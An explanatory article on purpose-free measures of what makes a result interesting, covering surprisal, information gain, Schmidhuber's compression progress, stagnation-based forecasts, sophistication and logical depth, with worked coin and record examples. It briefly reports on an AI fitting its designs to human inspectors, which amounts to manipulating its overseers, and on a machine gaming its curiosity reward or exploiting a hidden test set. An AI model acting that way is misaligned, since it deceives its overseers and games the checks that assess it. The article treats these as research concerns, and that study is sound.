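# Compression progress and information gain as purpose-free definitions of an interesting result

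## What it means to call a result interesting without naming a user

Purpose-free measures of interest are formulas that score a finding without reference to anyone's goals, decisions or tastes. The finding can be a pattern in a database, the outcome of an experiment or a theorem. Most of the formulas come from information theory and the theory of computation. The score may reflect how improbable the finding was, how far it shifts a set of beliefs, or how much it shortens a description of the data. These formulas are meant to replace a judgement that people otherwise make case by case.

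There are infinitely many prime numbers, and 7,919 × 6,841 = 54,173,879. Both statements are certain, but mathematicians have taught Euclid's proof of the first for more than two thousand years, while nobody has any reason to remember the second. A computer could print facts like the second indefinitely. Could a formula with no information about people rank the first as more interesting?

Some theorem-finding programs divide the length of a proof by the length of the statement, on the idea that a short statement with a long proof contains a lot. But Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that a routine computation can also need a long proof for a short statement. Euclid's proof takes only a few lines, so the ratio can easily rank the computation above Euclid's theorem. Gangloff also tried the ratio on Mathlib, the main library of machine-checked mathematics for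 the proof assistant Lean, whose contributors list the main results of each file. Within a subfield, the ratio ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one in 68.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A weighted mix of many features reached 78%, but Gangloff fitted the weights to the mathematicians' own choices, so that formula does use information about people.

### Who wants such a formula

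Data miners have wanted a definition of "interesting" that doesn't depend on a particular user since at least the 1990s. Their programs search databases for if-then rules and find far too many of them. In *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest*, Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken (2005) got 20,253 rules out of 5,690 records on researchers' productivity. Many such rules are true but worthless, such as the stock example "if the patient is pregnant, the patient is female". The paper also cites an earlier project in which medical experts found fewer than 1% of the discovered rules interesting. One remedy is to ask each user what they already believe and keep only the rules that contradict it, but writing those beliefs down takes the user a lot of time, and the list doesn't help with the next user. Carvalho and colleagues count more than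 40 measures that researchers proposed to avoid this, all of which need only the data.

A system that chooses its own research questions has no user's question to start from. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, gave a language model a dataset and let it propose hypotheses, then write and run the code to test them. The search needed some criterion to steer it, but they decided against an automated judge of "interestingness" because human scientists' ratings differ so much that a machine imitation of them would be unreliable. The same difficulty arises in mathematics, where most of the objects a program can define are not worth studying, as Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*,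 consider a more ambitious machine that improves itself without end by generating material and learning from it. They argue that people cannot filter this material by hand, and that a machine trained to predict human interest might choose badly, since what teaches a human something new may teach the machine nothing.

The remaining motive comes from AI safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged researchers to put more work into AI that has no model of human preferences or of what people approve of. They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city, with people inspecting its proposals before construction. If the AI has a model of human approval, a design that looks good is weaker evidence of a good design, because the AI may have fitted it to the inspectors. A model of humans also makes manipulation easier, and it makes some programming errors more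 dangerous. A bug that flips the sign of the system's objective would be less harmful if the objective were something abstract like puzzle solving. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that human preferences are the obvious source of information about what would be useful, and that a system without them is hard to put to good use. A purpose-free measure of interest looks like a way to recover some of that usefulness, by letting a system search for valuable results without learning what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant do not propose this, and they warn that even abstract tasks contain some information about the people who set them.

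The number of results to choose among is growing fast. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) attributes the increase partly to AI tools. Gault (2026) reported that the server now takes only two papers a month from each author.

### Beliefs and bits

Several of the measures treat probability as a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how confident an observer is that something is true. The observer updates this number on new evidence using Bayes' rule. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995), in *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, give the example of an observer who is 85% sure that students at a university rate instructors higher than courses. A new report then shows an instructor outscoring the course. If such a report has probability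 0.62 when the belief is true and 0.42 when it is false, the degree of belief rises to 0.85 × 0.62 divided by (0.85 × 0.62 + 0.15 × 0.42), or about 0.89. For a report that points the other way, with the likelihoods swapped, it falls to 0.79. The observer can also be a language model. Agarwal and colleagues ask one the same true-or-false question many times and turn the count of "true" answers into a probability.

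A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The surprisal of an observation is its improbability in bits:

surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the observer gave it beforehand. An observation with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain one has none. Surprisal also sets the length of messages. An efficient code gives short labels to probable outcomes and long labels to improbable ones, and no code can have an average length below the average surprisal, which information theorists call entropy.

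An improbable observation may still teach the observer nothing. Information gain is the quantity that measures learning: how far the evidence moves the observer's beliefs. The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior (the beliefs after the evidence) from the prior (the beliefs before it):

information gain = Σ posterior(h) × log₂ [posterior(h) / prior(h)]

with the sum running over every hypothesis h that the observer entertains. It is zero when the beliefs stay where they were. Many writers call the gain from one actual observation Bayesian surprise, an unlucky name given how easily it slides into surprisal.

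A coin shows the difference. It is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and the observer gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, so a head has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.7, about 0.51 bits. By Bayes' rule, belief in the biased coin rises from 0.50 to 0.45/0.70, or 0.64, and belief in the fair coin falls to 0.36. The information gain is

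0.64 × log₂(0.64/0.50) + 0.36 × log₂(0.36/0.50) ≈ 0.06 bits,

roughly a ninth of the surprisal. A tail would have been more improbable and more instructive, with a surprisal of 1.74 bits and a gain of 0.35. Before the toss, the observer can weight the two gains by their probabilities and expect to learn about 0.15 bits. Now let the observer become certain that the coin is fair. Every further toss has a surprisal of a full bit, for as long as anyone cares to keep tossing, and the information gain of every one of them is zero.

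### Descriptions

If a coin is fair, twenty heads in a row have a surprisal of 20 bits, and so does any particular jumble of twenty heads and tails. Most people would say that the run of heads has a pattern and the jumble has none, and surprisal under the fair-coin assumption cannot register that. Kolmogorov complexity can, at least for long strings. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string x on a fixed universal computer:

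K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is the computer, p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. A million heads in a row have a very low complexity, because "print H a million times" is a short program. For the record of a million fair tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chance of a random string having a complexity c or more bits below its own length is less than 2 to the power −c, which for 10 bits is under one in a thousand. Switching to another universal computer changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. However, no program can compute K for every string, so anyone who wants a usable score has to substitute something else.

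The usual substitute is a two-part description, made up of a model and the data encoded with that model, with the lengths of both counted. Suppose 1,000 coin tosses gave 900 heads. A plain record at one bit per toss takes 1,000 bits. Stating the number of heads takes about 10 bits, and a code suited to a 90% coin then records the tosses in about 469 bits, for a total of about 479. With 500 heads, the same procedure would take about 1,010 bits, 10 more than the plain record, because the model would not shorten the data. Minimum description length is the rule of picking the model with the smallest total.

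When an observer discovers the coin's bias and shortens its description of the tosses from 1,000 bits to 479, the 521 bits saved are its compression progress. A small part of the remaining description states the bias, and the rest records which tosses came up tails. Attempts to separate structure from noise start from this split. Finzi and colleagues, for example, define epiplexity as the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

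### Free of purpose, though rarely of an observer

Information gain does not depend on a purpose, so the head in the coin example yields 0.06 bits whether or not anyone has money on the next toss. A gambler would instead want to know the value of information, which does depend on a purpose because it measures how much the head raises the expected payoff of a particular decision. That value could be large, but it is zero if the gambler would place the same bet anyway.

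Information gain depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who starts out 99% sure that the coin is biased moves to 99.4% on seeing the same head, a gain of less than 0.002 bits. A measure is observer-relative when it depends on what an observer already knows or can compute, but it can still be purpose-free. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe interest this way, as a relation between an object and the learner's present state. The observer's computing power also matters. Pseudorandom data have low Kolmogorov complexity because they come from a short program and a short seed, but they look random to any observer with limited computing power who lacks the seed. Finzi and colleagues therefore make their measure depend on the observer, but they define it without reference to any task the observer might later perform.

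Older data mining terminology does not separate dependence on a user's beliefs from dependence on a user's purposes. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin call a measure objective if it depends only on the pattern and the data, and subjective if it also depends on the user. They class both unexpectedness, which concerns the user's beliefs, and actionability, which concerns what the user can do with the pattern, as subjective. They remark that evidence of insider trading is of great interest to Securities and Exchange Commission officials but of very little use to a homeless person in New York. This difference comes from the purposes of the people involved. Unexpectedness requires only a set of beliefs, so unlike actionability, it counts as purpose-free.

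Whose beliefs go into the formula also matters. A score for how much a finding would shift a human expert's beliefs is purpose-free, but a machine needs a model of the expert to compute it, and Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid such models. AutoDiscovery uses a language model's beliefs instead, which removes the need to interview experts. But the language model learned those beliefs largely from human writing, and Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world. The same formula may therefore suit someone building a discovery system but not a designer who wants to keep human models out.

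### Three tests

Asking whether a purpose-free measure works can mean at least three things, and a measure may do well on one and badly on another.

*Resistance to noise* is the most technical criterion. Random data should score low because it contains nothing to learn. Surprisal fails this test because it never falls, even over endless tosses of a fair coin. In the standard illustration, given by Herrmann and Schmidhuber, a learner rewarded for its own prediction errors will keep watching television static, which is always unpredictable but has no structure to find. Mathematics or a simulation can settle whether a measure passes, without relying on anyone's opinion.

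*Agreement with human surprise* does require people. The rule about pregnant patients reflects a real pattern, not a sampling accident, so a program with no knowledge of biology would gain information from it, but no doctor would be surprised. Even a measure that resists noise perfectly can therefore fill a report with things every reader already knew, if the observer in the formula knows much less than the reader.

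*Agreement with importance* concerns whether high-scoring results matter to people, for use or for understanding. Surprise is sometimes a poor guide to this, even in ordinary cases. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin describe a course in which only 8% of students returned their evaluations, where 60% to 90% is normal. This is unexpected, but they say the head of department can do nothing about it. When a professor with a long record of high ratings gets high ratings again, nobody is surprised, but the head can now nominate him for a teaching award. Novelty can also be a poor guide to which results are valued for understanding. Gangloff mentions the reformulation that adds no new fact but shortens many proofs, and the dull generalization that is new but takes only a routine adaptation of an old proof. In Mathlib, the theorems that mathematicians singled out tended to have statements with lower surprisal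 under a general language model. This is weak evidence about surprising theorems, because the surprisal is that of a formal statement's wording, which can be odd for reasons that have little to do with the mathematics.

Importance is also the hardest of these to observe. Researchers have to use stand-ins such as expert ratings, citations or lists of main results, and each distorts importance in its own way. For example, Gangloff notes that a theorem may be central in a text for purely pedagogical reasons.

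## Information gain and compression progress as definitions

Statisticians came to information gain through a practical problem, which experiment to run when several are possible. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted Claude Shannon's theory of communication to it. The experimenter begins with a prior over some unknown quantity θ, such as the bias of a coin or the effect of a drug. Every possible outcome x would turn that prior into a different posterior. Lindley's measure averages the gain over the outcomes, weighting each by how probable the experimenter thinks it is:

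expected information gain = Σₓ p(x) × Σ_θ p(θ|x) × log₂ [p(θ|x) / p(θ)]

The best experiment is the one with the largest expected information gain. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) calls this quantity the mutual information between the unknown and the outcome. It is zero when the experimenter can already predict the outcome exactly.

A coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, with even odds between the two. Tossing it once has an expected information gain of about 0.15 bits. Weighing it on a scale that identifies it correctly 90% of the time has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. Weighing is therefore the better experiment by this measure, regardless of why the experimenter wants to identify the coin.

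*Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes Lindley's suggestion as scoring a posterior by its negative entropy, which measures how concentrated it is. On average this gives the same answer as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but for a single result the two can have opposite signs. An observer who is 90% sure that the coin is biased and then sees a tail drops to 64%. The observer's uncertainty has doubled, from 0.47 bits to 0.94, so the entropy score registers a loss of information. The divergence gives a gain of 0.34 bits, because the observer's beliefs changed. The difference doesn't matter for choosing an experiment, but it does for judging whether a finished result is interesting. The divergence looks like the better candidate for that, since a result that upsets a confident belief should count as interesting.

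### Knowledge without a decision

Lindley wanted this number for design problems where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". He contrasted his approach with that of David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how well they serve decision-makers. Other statisticians also started from decisions, an approach that *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) traces from Leonard Savage's axioms for ranking decisions by expected utility to the work of Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's example, someone inspects a sample of manufactured items for defects and then accepts or rejects the whole lot. If no possible sample could change that decision, sampling has no value in their framework. By Lindley's measure, the sample would still have value because it narrows down the defect rate.

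José Bernardo connected the two approaches in 1979. He treated inference as a decision in which the experimenter's only act is to report a probability distribution, which then receives a score. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) sets out his two requirements for the score. It must be proper, meaning that experimenters do best on average by reporting their actual beliefs, and local, meaning that it depends only on the probability they gave to the value that turns out to be true. Under mild smoothness conditions, only a logarithmic score satisfies both. The score is the logarithm of p(θ) at the true θ before the experimenter sees the data x, and the logarithm of p(θ|x) afterwards. The average improvement is Lindley's formula. Expected information gain therefore has a place in decision theory as the expected gain in utility for someone who cares only about reporting accurate beliefs, although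 Lindley had not offered it as a utility.

The formula still needs a θ, and somebody has to choose it. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) allows θ to be a set of real-world quantities, the parameters of a model or something as abstract as future predictions. A clinical trial may provide a lot of information about a drug's effect on blood pressure and almost none about its effect on sleep. The measure needs no purpose once θ is chosen, but it does not determine which θ is worth knowing about.

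### Schmidhuber's definition

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted a definition of interest that would apply to a working physicist, but also to an infant or robot exploring a room without a list of hypotheses and their probabilities. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) starts from an observer that stores everything it has sensed and done, and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. He considers this much storage plausible, estimating that half of a human brain's synapses could hold a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits per second.

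He calls data beautiful, for a given observer at a given time, to the extent that the observer can encode it briefly. If the observer has seen many faces, it can store a typical face and encode a new one by its deviations from that. A face with few deviations takes few bits, so it should look more beautiful. Interest is the change in beauty. Write B(D, O(t)) for the beauty of data D to an observer in state O at time t. In discrete steps:

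I(D, O(t)) = B(D, O(t)) − B(D, O(t−1))

Schmidhuber introduces beauty, B, as proportional to the number of bits, but in all his examples beauty rises as the number of bits falls. The formula works if B is minus the description length. Interest is then the old length minus the new length, which is compression progress. The old and new compressors must encode the same data, or a change in the data could be mistaken for learning.

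Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large improvement in compression. His example is the law of gravity, which takes a few symbols to write and shortens the record of every falling apple. General relativity shortened the record again by accounting for observations that deviated from Newton's predictions.

Two cases show why Schmidhuber measures interestingness by the change in beauty rather than by beauty itself. An observer in a dark room receives perfectly compressible input, whose description is short almost from the start and then can't be shortened further. An observer watching white noise on a screen can never make the description shorter than the data. The two inputs have surprisal at opposite extremes, but both are boring and both yield zero compression progress. A later overview, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, describes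 an imaginary world of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box holds a noise generator. A machine rewarded for compression progress only needs to learn to open the next red box.

So the definition resists noise well, provided the observer can recognise the noise as noise. It also depends unusually heavily on the observer. A very short program can generate the digits of π, but an observer that predicts each digit from the last few by counting frequencies will never beat chance, so it will find π as uninteresting as random noise. Schmidhuber explains taste in music the same way. A song someone has just heard ten times offers no more progress, while twelve-tone music offers little to a listener without the training to find its regularities.

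### No outside reward

Schmidhuber explicitly excludes other people's goals and the observer's own comforts. A hot bath on a cold day or a song associated with a first kiss may feel beautiful, but he says these pleasures come from external rewards and are not the kind of beauty he means. In the formal version, the agent's total reward is the sum of an external part, such as a penalty for bumping into a wall, and an internal part for compression progress. He then sets the external part to zero.

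His reason for building in such a drive is nevertheless practical. External rewards are rare in realistic settings, and he assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve later problems. He sets aside cases in which curiosity harms the agent. Usefulness therefore justifies the drive but plays no part in scoring any particular finding.

Schmidhuber's evidence that the theory describes what people find interesting was informal. He mentioned the grin he saw in the mirror whenever his juggling improved, and his small daughter's grin when she first stood up. He also suggested testing whether people feel most rewarded when their predictions improve fastest, by having them learn to anticipate sequences of events and rate how rewarding it felt.

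Because interest is a difference in description length, the scores from every step on a fixed set of data sum to the first description length minus the last, as long as setbacks count as negative. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, use this to keep a machine from gaming its curiosity reward. They reward the machine for improvement on a fixed, hidden test set. Its total reward then equals its overall improvement on that set, so it cannot keep collecting reward while its performance stagnates. They checked the core of the argument in Lean. In their experiments, the scheme also resisted distraction by television static, although a machine that repeatedly received exact scores from the same test set could learn to exploit it.

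Schmidhuber's own observer has a history that grows with every action, so each step compares two compressors on a longer record than the step before. The observer can always get more reward by collecting new data. This allows an objection by Rayhawk, which Looks (2010) reports in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, that some of what counts as interesting under this definition does not interest people.

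### A thousand yes-or-no records

Suppose an observer has 1,000 yes-or-no records, 900 of which are yes. Storing them takes 1,000 bits without a model and about 469 bits with a code that assumes 90% are yes.

Stating the exact number of yeses would add about 10 bits, but a thousand records are too few to determine the underlying rate that precisely, so an approximate rate is enough. Five bits can specify one of 32 evenly spaced rates. The nearest to 0.9 is 29/32, or about 0.906, and using it instead adds only a third of a bit to the encoded data. The new description is about 474 bits long. This saves about 526 bits, which is how interesting the result is by Schmidhuber's definition.

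One record could show that 900 of 1,000 patients who took a new drug recovered from a disease that usually kills. Another could show that 900 of 1,000 grains of sand were pale. The two files can be identical, bit for bit. If the observer knew equally little about both beforehand, the saving is 526 bits either way.

The qualification matters because a doctor who has watched this disease kill most of its victims starts with a different code, which needs many bits to record a recovery. That doctor can save more than 526 bits by learning that the drug changes the odds. Background knowledge can therefore distinguish the drug result from the sand result to some extent, but it does so through what the doctor expected. A geologist who was just as sure that the sand on that beach is dark would save the same number of bits, and the calculation would still leave out the patients' lives.

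A second batch of 1,000 patients with the same recovery rate would bring almost no compression progress, because the observer would encode it in 469 bits from the start. But the second batch could matter more to a drug regulator than the first.

### Interest as a forecast

Compression progress measures how much an observer has learned after it has done the work. In a May 2026 paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that a machine deciding what to study next needs that information beforehand. In everyday speech, too, people often call something interesting because they suspect there is more to find in it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interest as *expected future* compression progress, and they ask whether past progress helps predict it.

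They see several difficulties with the obvious approach of training a second model to make this forecast. The correct forecast changes as the learner learns, because an object that taught it something yesterday is boring today. Each training example takes a lot of computation, since measuring how much the learner gains from an object may require a full run of training on it. And when a learner improves after seeing thousands of examples, it is hard to tell which ones caused the improvement.

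Herrmann and Schmidhuber instead use a curve that any string of data has in principle. Let Kʳ(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps of computation, and plot it against r. For a million digits of π, if r allows little more than copying, the program must contain all the digits, which take about 3.3 million bits. When r is large enough for a short program to calculate the digits, the curve drops sharply. Each such drop is a discovery that takes a certain amount of computation to make. To make the curve relative to an observer, they take x to be the observer's compressed history with the new object attached. The object may be noise that adds nothing, or it may have a pattern of its own. The most interesting objects in their sense also help compress the history further, much as a table of planetary positions could help someone find the law that governs falling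 apples.

An observer has seen this curve up to some point and wants to know whether it will drop again. The proof works by counting strings. Split the shortest known description into a model, which states regularities, and a remainder of random detail. (The length of the model at the last drop is the string's sophistication, one of several attempts to measure structure.) Suppose the last drop came with a model of m bits, the total description is now k bits, and the observer has since considered models of up to t bits without finding anything better. If no further drop exists, k − m bits of random detail are free to vary, so about 2^(k−m) strings fit what the observer has seen. If there is another drop, the model must have at least t bits, which leaves at most about k − t bits for random detail and about 2^(k−t) strings. When all of these strings are equally probable, the chance of another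 drop is roughly

2^(k−t) / 2^(k−m) = 2^−(t−m)

Every further bit of fruitless search halves the chance, so ten bits reduce it about a thousandfold. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call t − m the stagnation length. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter once the observer knows this length. This is surprising because existing curiosity methods often send a learner wherever its recent progress was largest.

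The formula leaves out a factor that can grow as a power of the string's length. For a million-bit string, this can amount to 20 bits or more in the exponent, so the halving rule is of little use for short stagnations. The stagnation length is measured in bits of model, not seconds. The proof converts it into running time using the busy beaver function, the largest number of steps that a halting program of a given length can take. That function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, and most of the running times in the theorem are physically impossible.

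### What the forecast assumes about the world

The halving rule above treats all strings of the same length as equally probable. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call this the length prior and picture a monkey typing the data at random. Under their alternative, the algorithmic prior, the monkey types a program and the data are whatever the program prints, which makes simple strings much more probable. The chance of another drop still falls exponentially with stagnation, but a further drop cuts the description to about halfway between k and t, whereas under the length prior it saves only about 2 bits on average.

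If k exceeds t by 100 bits, the saving is 50 bits instead of 2. The drop is also about 99 times as likely, so the expected future progress is roughly 2,500 times as large from the same observations. A third prior, the speed prior, penalises programs for long running times as well as for length. In the theoretical limit, the chance of another drop under this prior is practically zero, because any better description should have been found already.

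The theory does not determine which of these priors fits the actual world. In *Position*, the conference version of the argument, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) describe the link between past and future progress as "highly sensitive to the underlying distribution of objects". They also doubt that any of the three priors suits the richest subjects, such as weather, living things and Conway's Game of Life, which seem to yield one layer of regularities after another. For these subjects, they expect a long record of discoveries to predict future progress better than the date of the last discovery does. They have not yet found a prior under which this holds.

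A critic might object that scientists judge a problem by its content, not by the shape of a curve. One reply is that knowing the content amounts to having a better prior. Someone who recognises a string as a mathematical proof will expect steadier progress from it than from a string known to be mostly noise. This seems right, but it means that much of the judgement of what is interesting comes from the prior rather than the formula.

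To find out whether the pattern survives at realistic running times, they ran every short program in three very simple computing systems, each for up to 100,000 steps:

- A 2-tag system repeatedly reads the first symbol of a string, deletes the first two and appends whatever its rules prescribe. They ran about 120 million rule sets, all starting from the string "aaa".
- Rule 110 updates a row of cells, each on or off, according to the state of the cell and its two neighbours. They used a ring of 512 cells and about 34 million starting patterns.
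- Brainfuck is a programming language with eight one-character instructions. They dropped the one that reads input and ran all 2.3 billion or so programs of up to 11 instructions.

They could draw an output's actual curve when several programs produced it in different numbers of steps, and they averaged these curves over outputs, weighted by each prior. In all three systems, the longer an output had gone without a shorter program, the less shortening remained, and the algorithmic prior again predicted more shortening than the length prior. The speed prior predicted more than it does in theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly. The agreement across different systems suggests that the trend does not depend on the busy beaver function. These outputs are still far from a scientific dataset, since programs this short leave little room for a deep discovery or a long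 series of them.

### Language models as judges

An easier way to find out what is interesting is to ask a language model. OMNI does this to choose a learning machine's next task, on the theory that models trained on human writing have absorbed human ideas of what is new and worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice, but they object to using it for a machine that is supposed to keep improving without people.

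Their main objection is that what teaches a human may teach the machine nothing. They don't think the language model could avoid this by judging for itself instead of imitating people, because current models have no special access to what they themselves are about to learn and so assess their own training material from the outside. Human taste is also least reliable in areas no human has explored, where a machine that improves without limit would have to work. They allow that all general intelligences may come to share a sense of what is interesting, but see no grounds for assuming that today's language models are close to it. None of their experiments involves a language model, so they support these claims by argument alone.

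The argument is also about what a machine can learn from. Someone who wants results that matter to people could accept all of it and still prefer OMNI, because a judge that imitates human interest is at least designed to find such results.

### How the three measures differ

Between information gain and compression progress lies a third measure, learning progress, which is the improvement of a model on some chosen objective. Schmidhuber's own machines moved through versions of all of these. In 1990 he rewarded a machine for its prediction errors, and in 1991, having seen that noise would trap it, for reductions in those errors. By 1995 the reward was the divergence between prior and posterior. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that the three measures overlap heavily, but that none of them contains the others. The thousand records show how far apart they can be:

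| Measure | What it compares, before and after | 900 yeses | 500 yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Beliefs about the rate | 4.7 bits | 3.9 bits |
| Learning progress | Bits needed for the records, given the model | 531 bits | 0 bits |
| Compression progress | Bits needed for the records and the model together | 526 bits | 0 bits |

The first row assumes an observer who initially considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally probable. After 500 yeses, this observer has learned that the rate is close to a half, and the information gain is nearly as large as it would be for learning that the rate is close to 90%. The other two measures are zero, because knowing that the rate is a half does not shorten the records. A trial showing that a treatment does no better than a coin toss can therefore be informative without producing any compression progress.

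Learning progress depends on the objective. If the objective is the number of bits needed to encode the data, as it is for most language models during training, the measure is purpose-free and close to compression progress. If the objective is a game score or a trading strategy's profit, the measure is not purpose-free.

The other difference is that compression progress counts the bits needed to describe the model, and learning progress doesn't. In the table this is only 5 bits, but it can be far more. Suppose a large neural network memorises 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The bits it needs to encode those tosses fall from 1,000 to zero, so learning progress is 1,000 bits, even though the tosses are pure noise. Compression progress is zero, because the tosses now take up 1,000 bits in the network's weights. Measuring learning progress on fresh tosses would also reveal the memorising.

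Information gain has no penalty for the model either, and whether it counts noise depends on the choice of θ. If θ is the rate, the gain from 1,000 fair tosses is the 3.9 bits in the table. If θ is the exact sequence of heads and tails, the observer starts with 2^1000 equally probable possibilities and ends with one, so the gain is 1,000 bits, the same as the surprisal.

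## Measures that separate structure from noise

Random strings rarely compress much, which helps address the worry that purpose-free measures reward noise. A random string of n bits has less than one chance in 2^c of having a description at least c bits shorter than itself. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and a description that short is a program of at most n − c bits. At most 2^(n−c) such programs exist, because on the computers that the theory uses, no program may be the beginning of another.

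The chance of saving 20 bits or more on noise is therefore less than one in a million. Finzi and colleagues note that the saving can serve as a test statistic for the hypothesis that a string is random. An observer who saves 526 bits on 1,000 yes-or-no records, as in the example with 900 yeses, can dismiss luck as the explanation. The bound also covers ordinary compression software, because it only requires the observer to choose a code before seeing the data.

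### Paying for the search

People rarely decide in advance which pattern to look for. Suppose someone tries a million candidate patterns on random data and counts every one that saves at least 10 bits. Each candidate has a chance of up to 1 in 1,024 of doing so, so the search can produce up to about 1,000 false finds on average. The luckiest candidate may save about 20 bits, since a saving that large can have a chance of about one in a million and the search makes a million attempts.

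The mistake is to leave out the bits needed to say which pattern the description uses. Naming one pattern among a million takes log₂ 1,000,000 bits, or about 20. With those bits included, a pattern that saves 10 bits on the data makes the whole description 10 bits longer, and the luckiest candidate leaves its length roughly unchanged. To shorten the whole description by 10 bits, a pattern has to save 30 on the data. The expected number of false finds at that level is a million divided by 2^30, or about 0.001, so searching all million patterns is now about as likely to produce a false find as testing a single pattern was.

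Statisticians account for the number of hypotheses tested with the Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value a million times smaller when someone tests a million hypotheses. Bayes' rule has this effect too if the observer spreads the prior evenly over the hypotheses. Each one starts at a probability of one in a million, and 10 bits of evidence raise it only to about one in a thousand. Data miners can also run the same search on shuffled data to see how many patterns turn up by chance.

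The names can differ in length. An observer can give a favoured pattern a 3-bit name if other names get longer. The score then reflects earlier knowledge, because a pattern the observer half expected needs less evidence. But the observer has to assign the short names before seeing which patterns do well. A scientist who tries 1,000 analyses and reports the best one as if it were the only one has left out about 10 bits, and readers can't correct for this unless they know about the other 999.

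Compression resists noise if the observer counts the whole search against the saving, but a large saving can still be trivial. A million zeros shrink to almost nothing, a bigger saving than any scientific dataset of that length is likely to give. Kolmogorov complexity has the opposite fault, because it is highest for coin tosses. Several researchers have therefore looked for a quantity that is low for both strings of zeros and coin tosses.

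### Sophistication

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, illustrate the problem with cream mixing into coffee. At first the cup is easy to describe, because the cream sits in a layer on top of the coffee. It is also easy to describe once the two have mixed completely. In between, the cream forms tendrils that take many more words to describe. Entropy rises throughout, so it can't measure this kind of complexity, which peaks in the middle.

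One candidate goes back to Andrei Kolmogorov, and Moshe Koppel gave it a formal definition in the 1980s under the name sophistication. Take a string x and consider finite sets of strings that contain it. Each set S is a possible model of x. A two-part description first specifies S, which takes K(S) bits, and then picks out x among the members of S, which takes log₂|S| bits. Sophistication is the length of the shortest model whose two-part description comes within a small allowance c of the best possible:

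soph(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }

For a typical record of 1,000 tosses with 900 heads, S could be the set of all records with exactly 900 heads. The description of that set counts as structure, and it takes a short program plus about 10 bits. Picking out one record from the set takes about 464 more bits, which don't count as structure.

A string of a million zeros has a sophistication close to zero because its whole description is short. A typical string of a million coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its best model is the set of all strings of that length. Both strings should score low. The digits of π also score close to zero, because a short program prints them and sophistication can exceed Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant.

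The low score for π is one case of a wider problem. Aaronson and colleagues show that when a short program with some random input produces a string, the string almost certainly has low sophistication. This is because the set of all outputs about as probable as the actual one can serve as the model, and specifying that set takes only a few bits more than the program. Their simulated coffee cup starts in a simple state and changes by a simple rule, so its sophistication never becomes large, even when tendrils form.

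Highly sophisticated strings exist, but the proof that they exist constructs them artificially, and nobody can identify one. Finzi and colleagues trace this to Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has a limit above which it cannot prove how complex a particular string is. On typical machines the limit is a few thousand bits at most. Proving that a string is highly sophisticated would also prove that it is highly complex, so the same limit applies.

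A slight increase in the allowance c can also make a string's sophistication fall from nearly the length of the string to almost nothing. Adding c to the score and minimising the total removes this sensitivity, but no program can compute the result, and even a rough estimate requires searching over models and encodings of the data at the same time.

### Logical depth

In 1988, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed measuring a string by computing time instead of bits. A string's logical depth is roughly the number of steps its shortest program needs to print it. Bennett connected depth with the value of a message, which he took to be the work that its sender plausibly did and its receiver doesn't have to repeat. A record of coin tosses contains a lot of information but has little value. A table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century contains no more information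 than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from calculating them.

Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, uses all the programs that print x, because the running time of the shortest one alone would be a fragile measure. A program one bit longer might be far faster. The string x is t steps deep with b bits of confidence if, among runs of randomly typed programs that print x and then stop, fewer than one in 2^b finishes within t steps. For b = 20, someone who claims that x came from a process shorter than t steps is proposing something less likely than one in a million.

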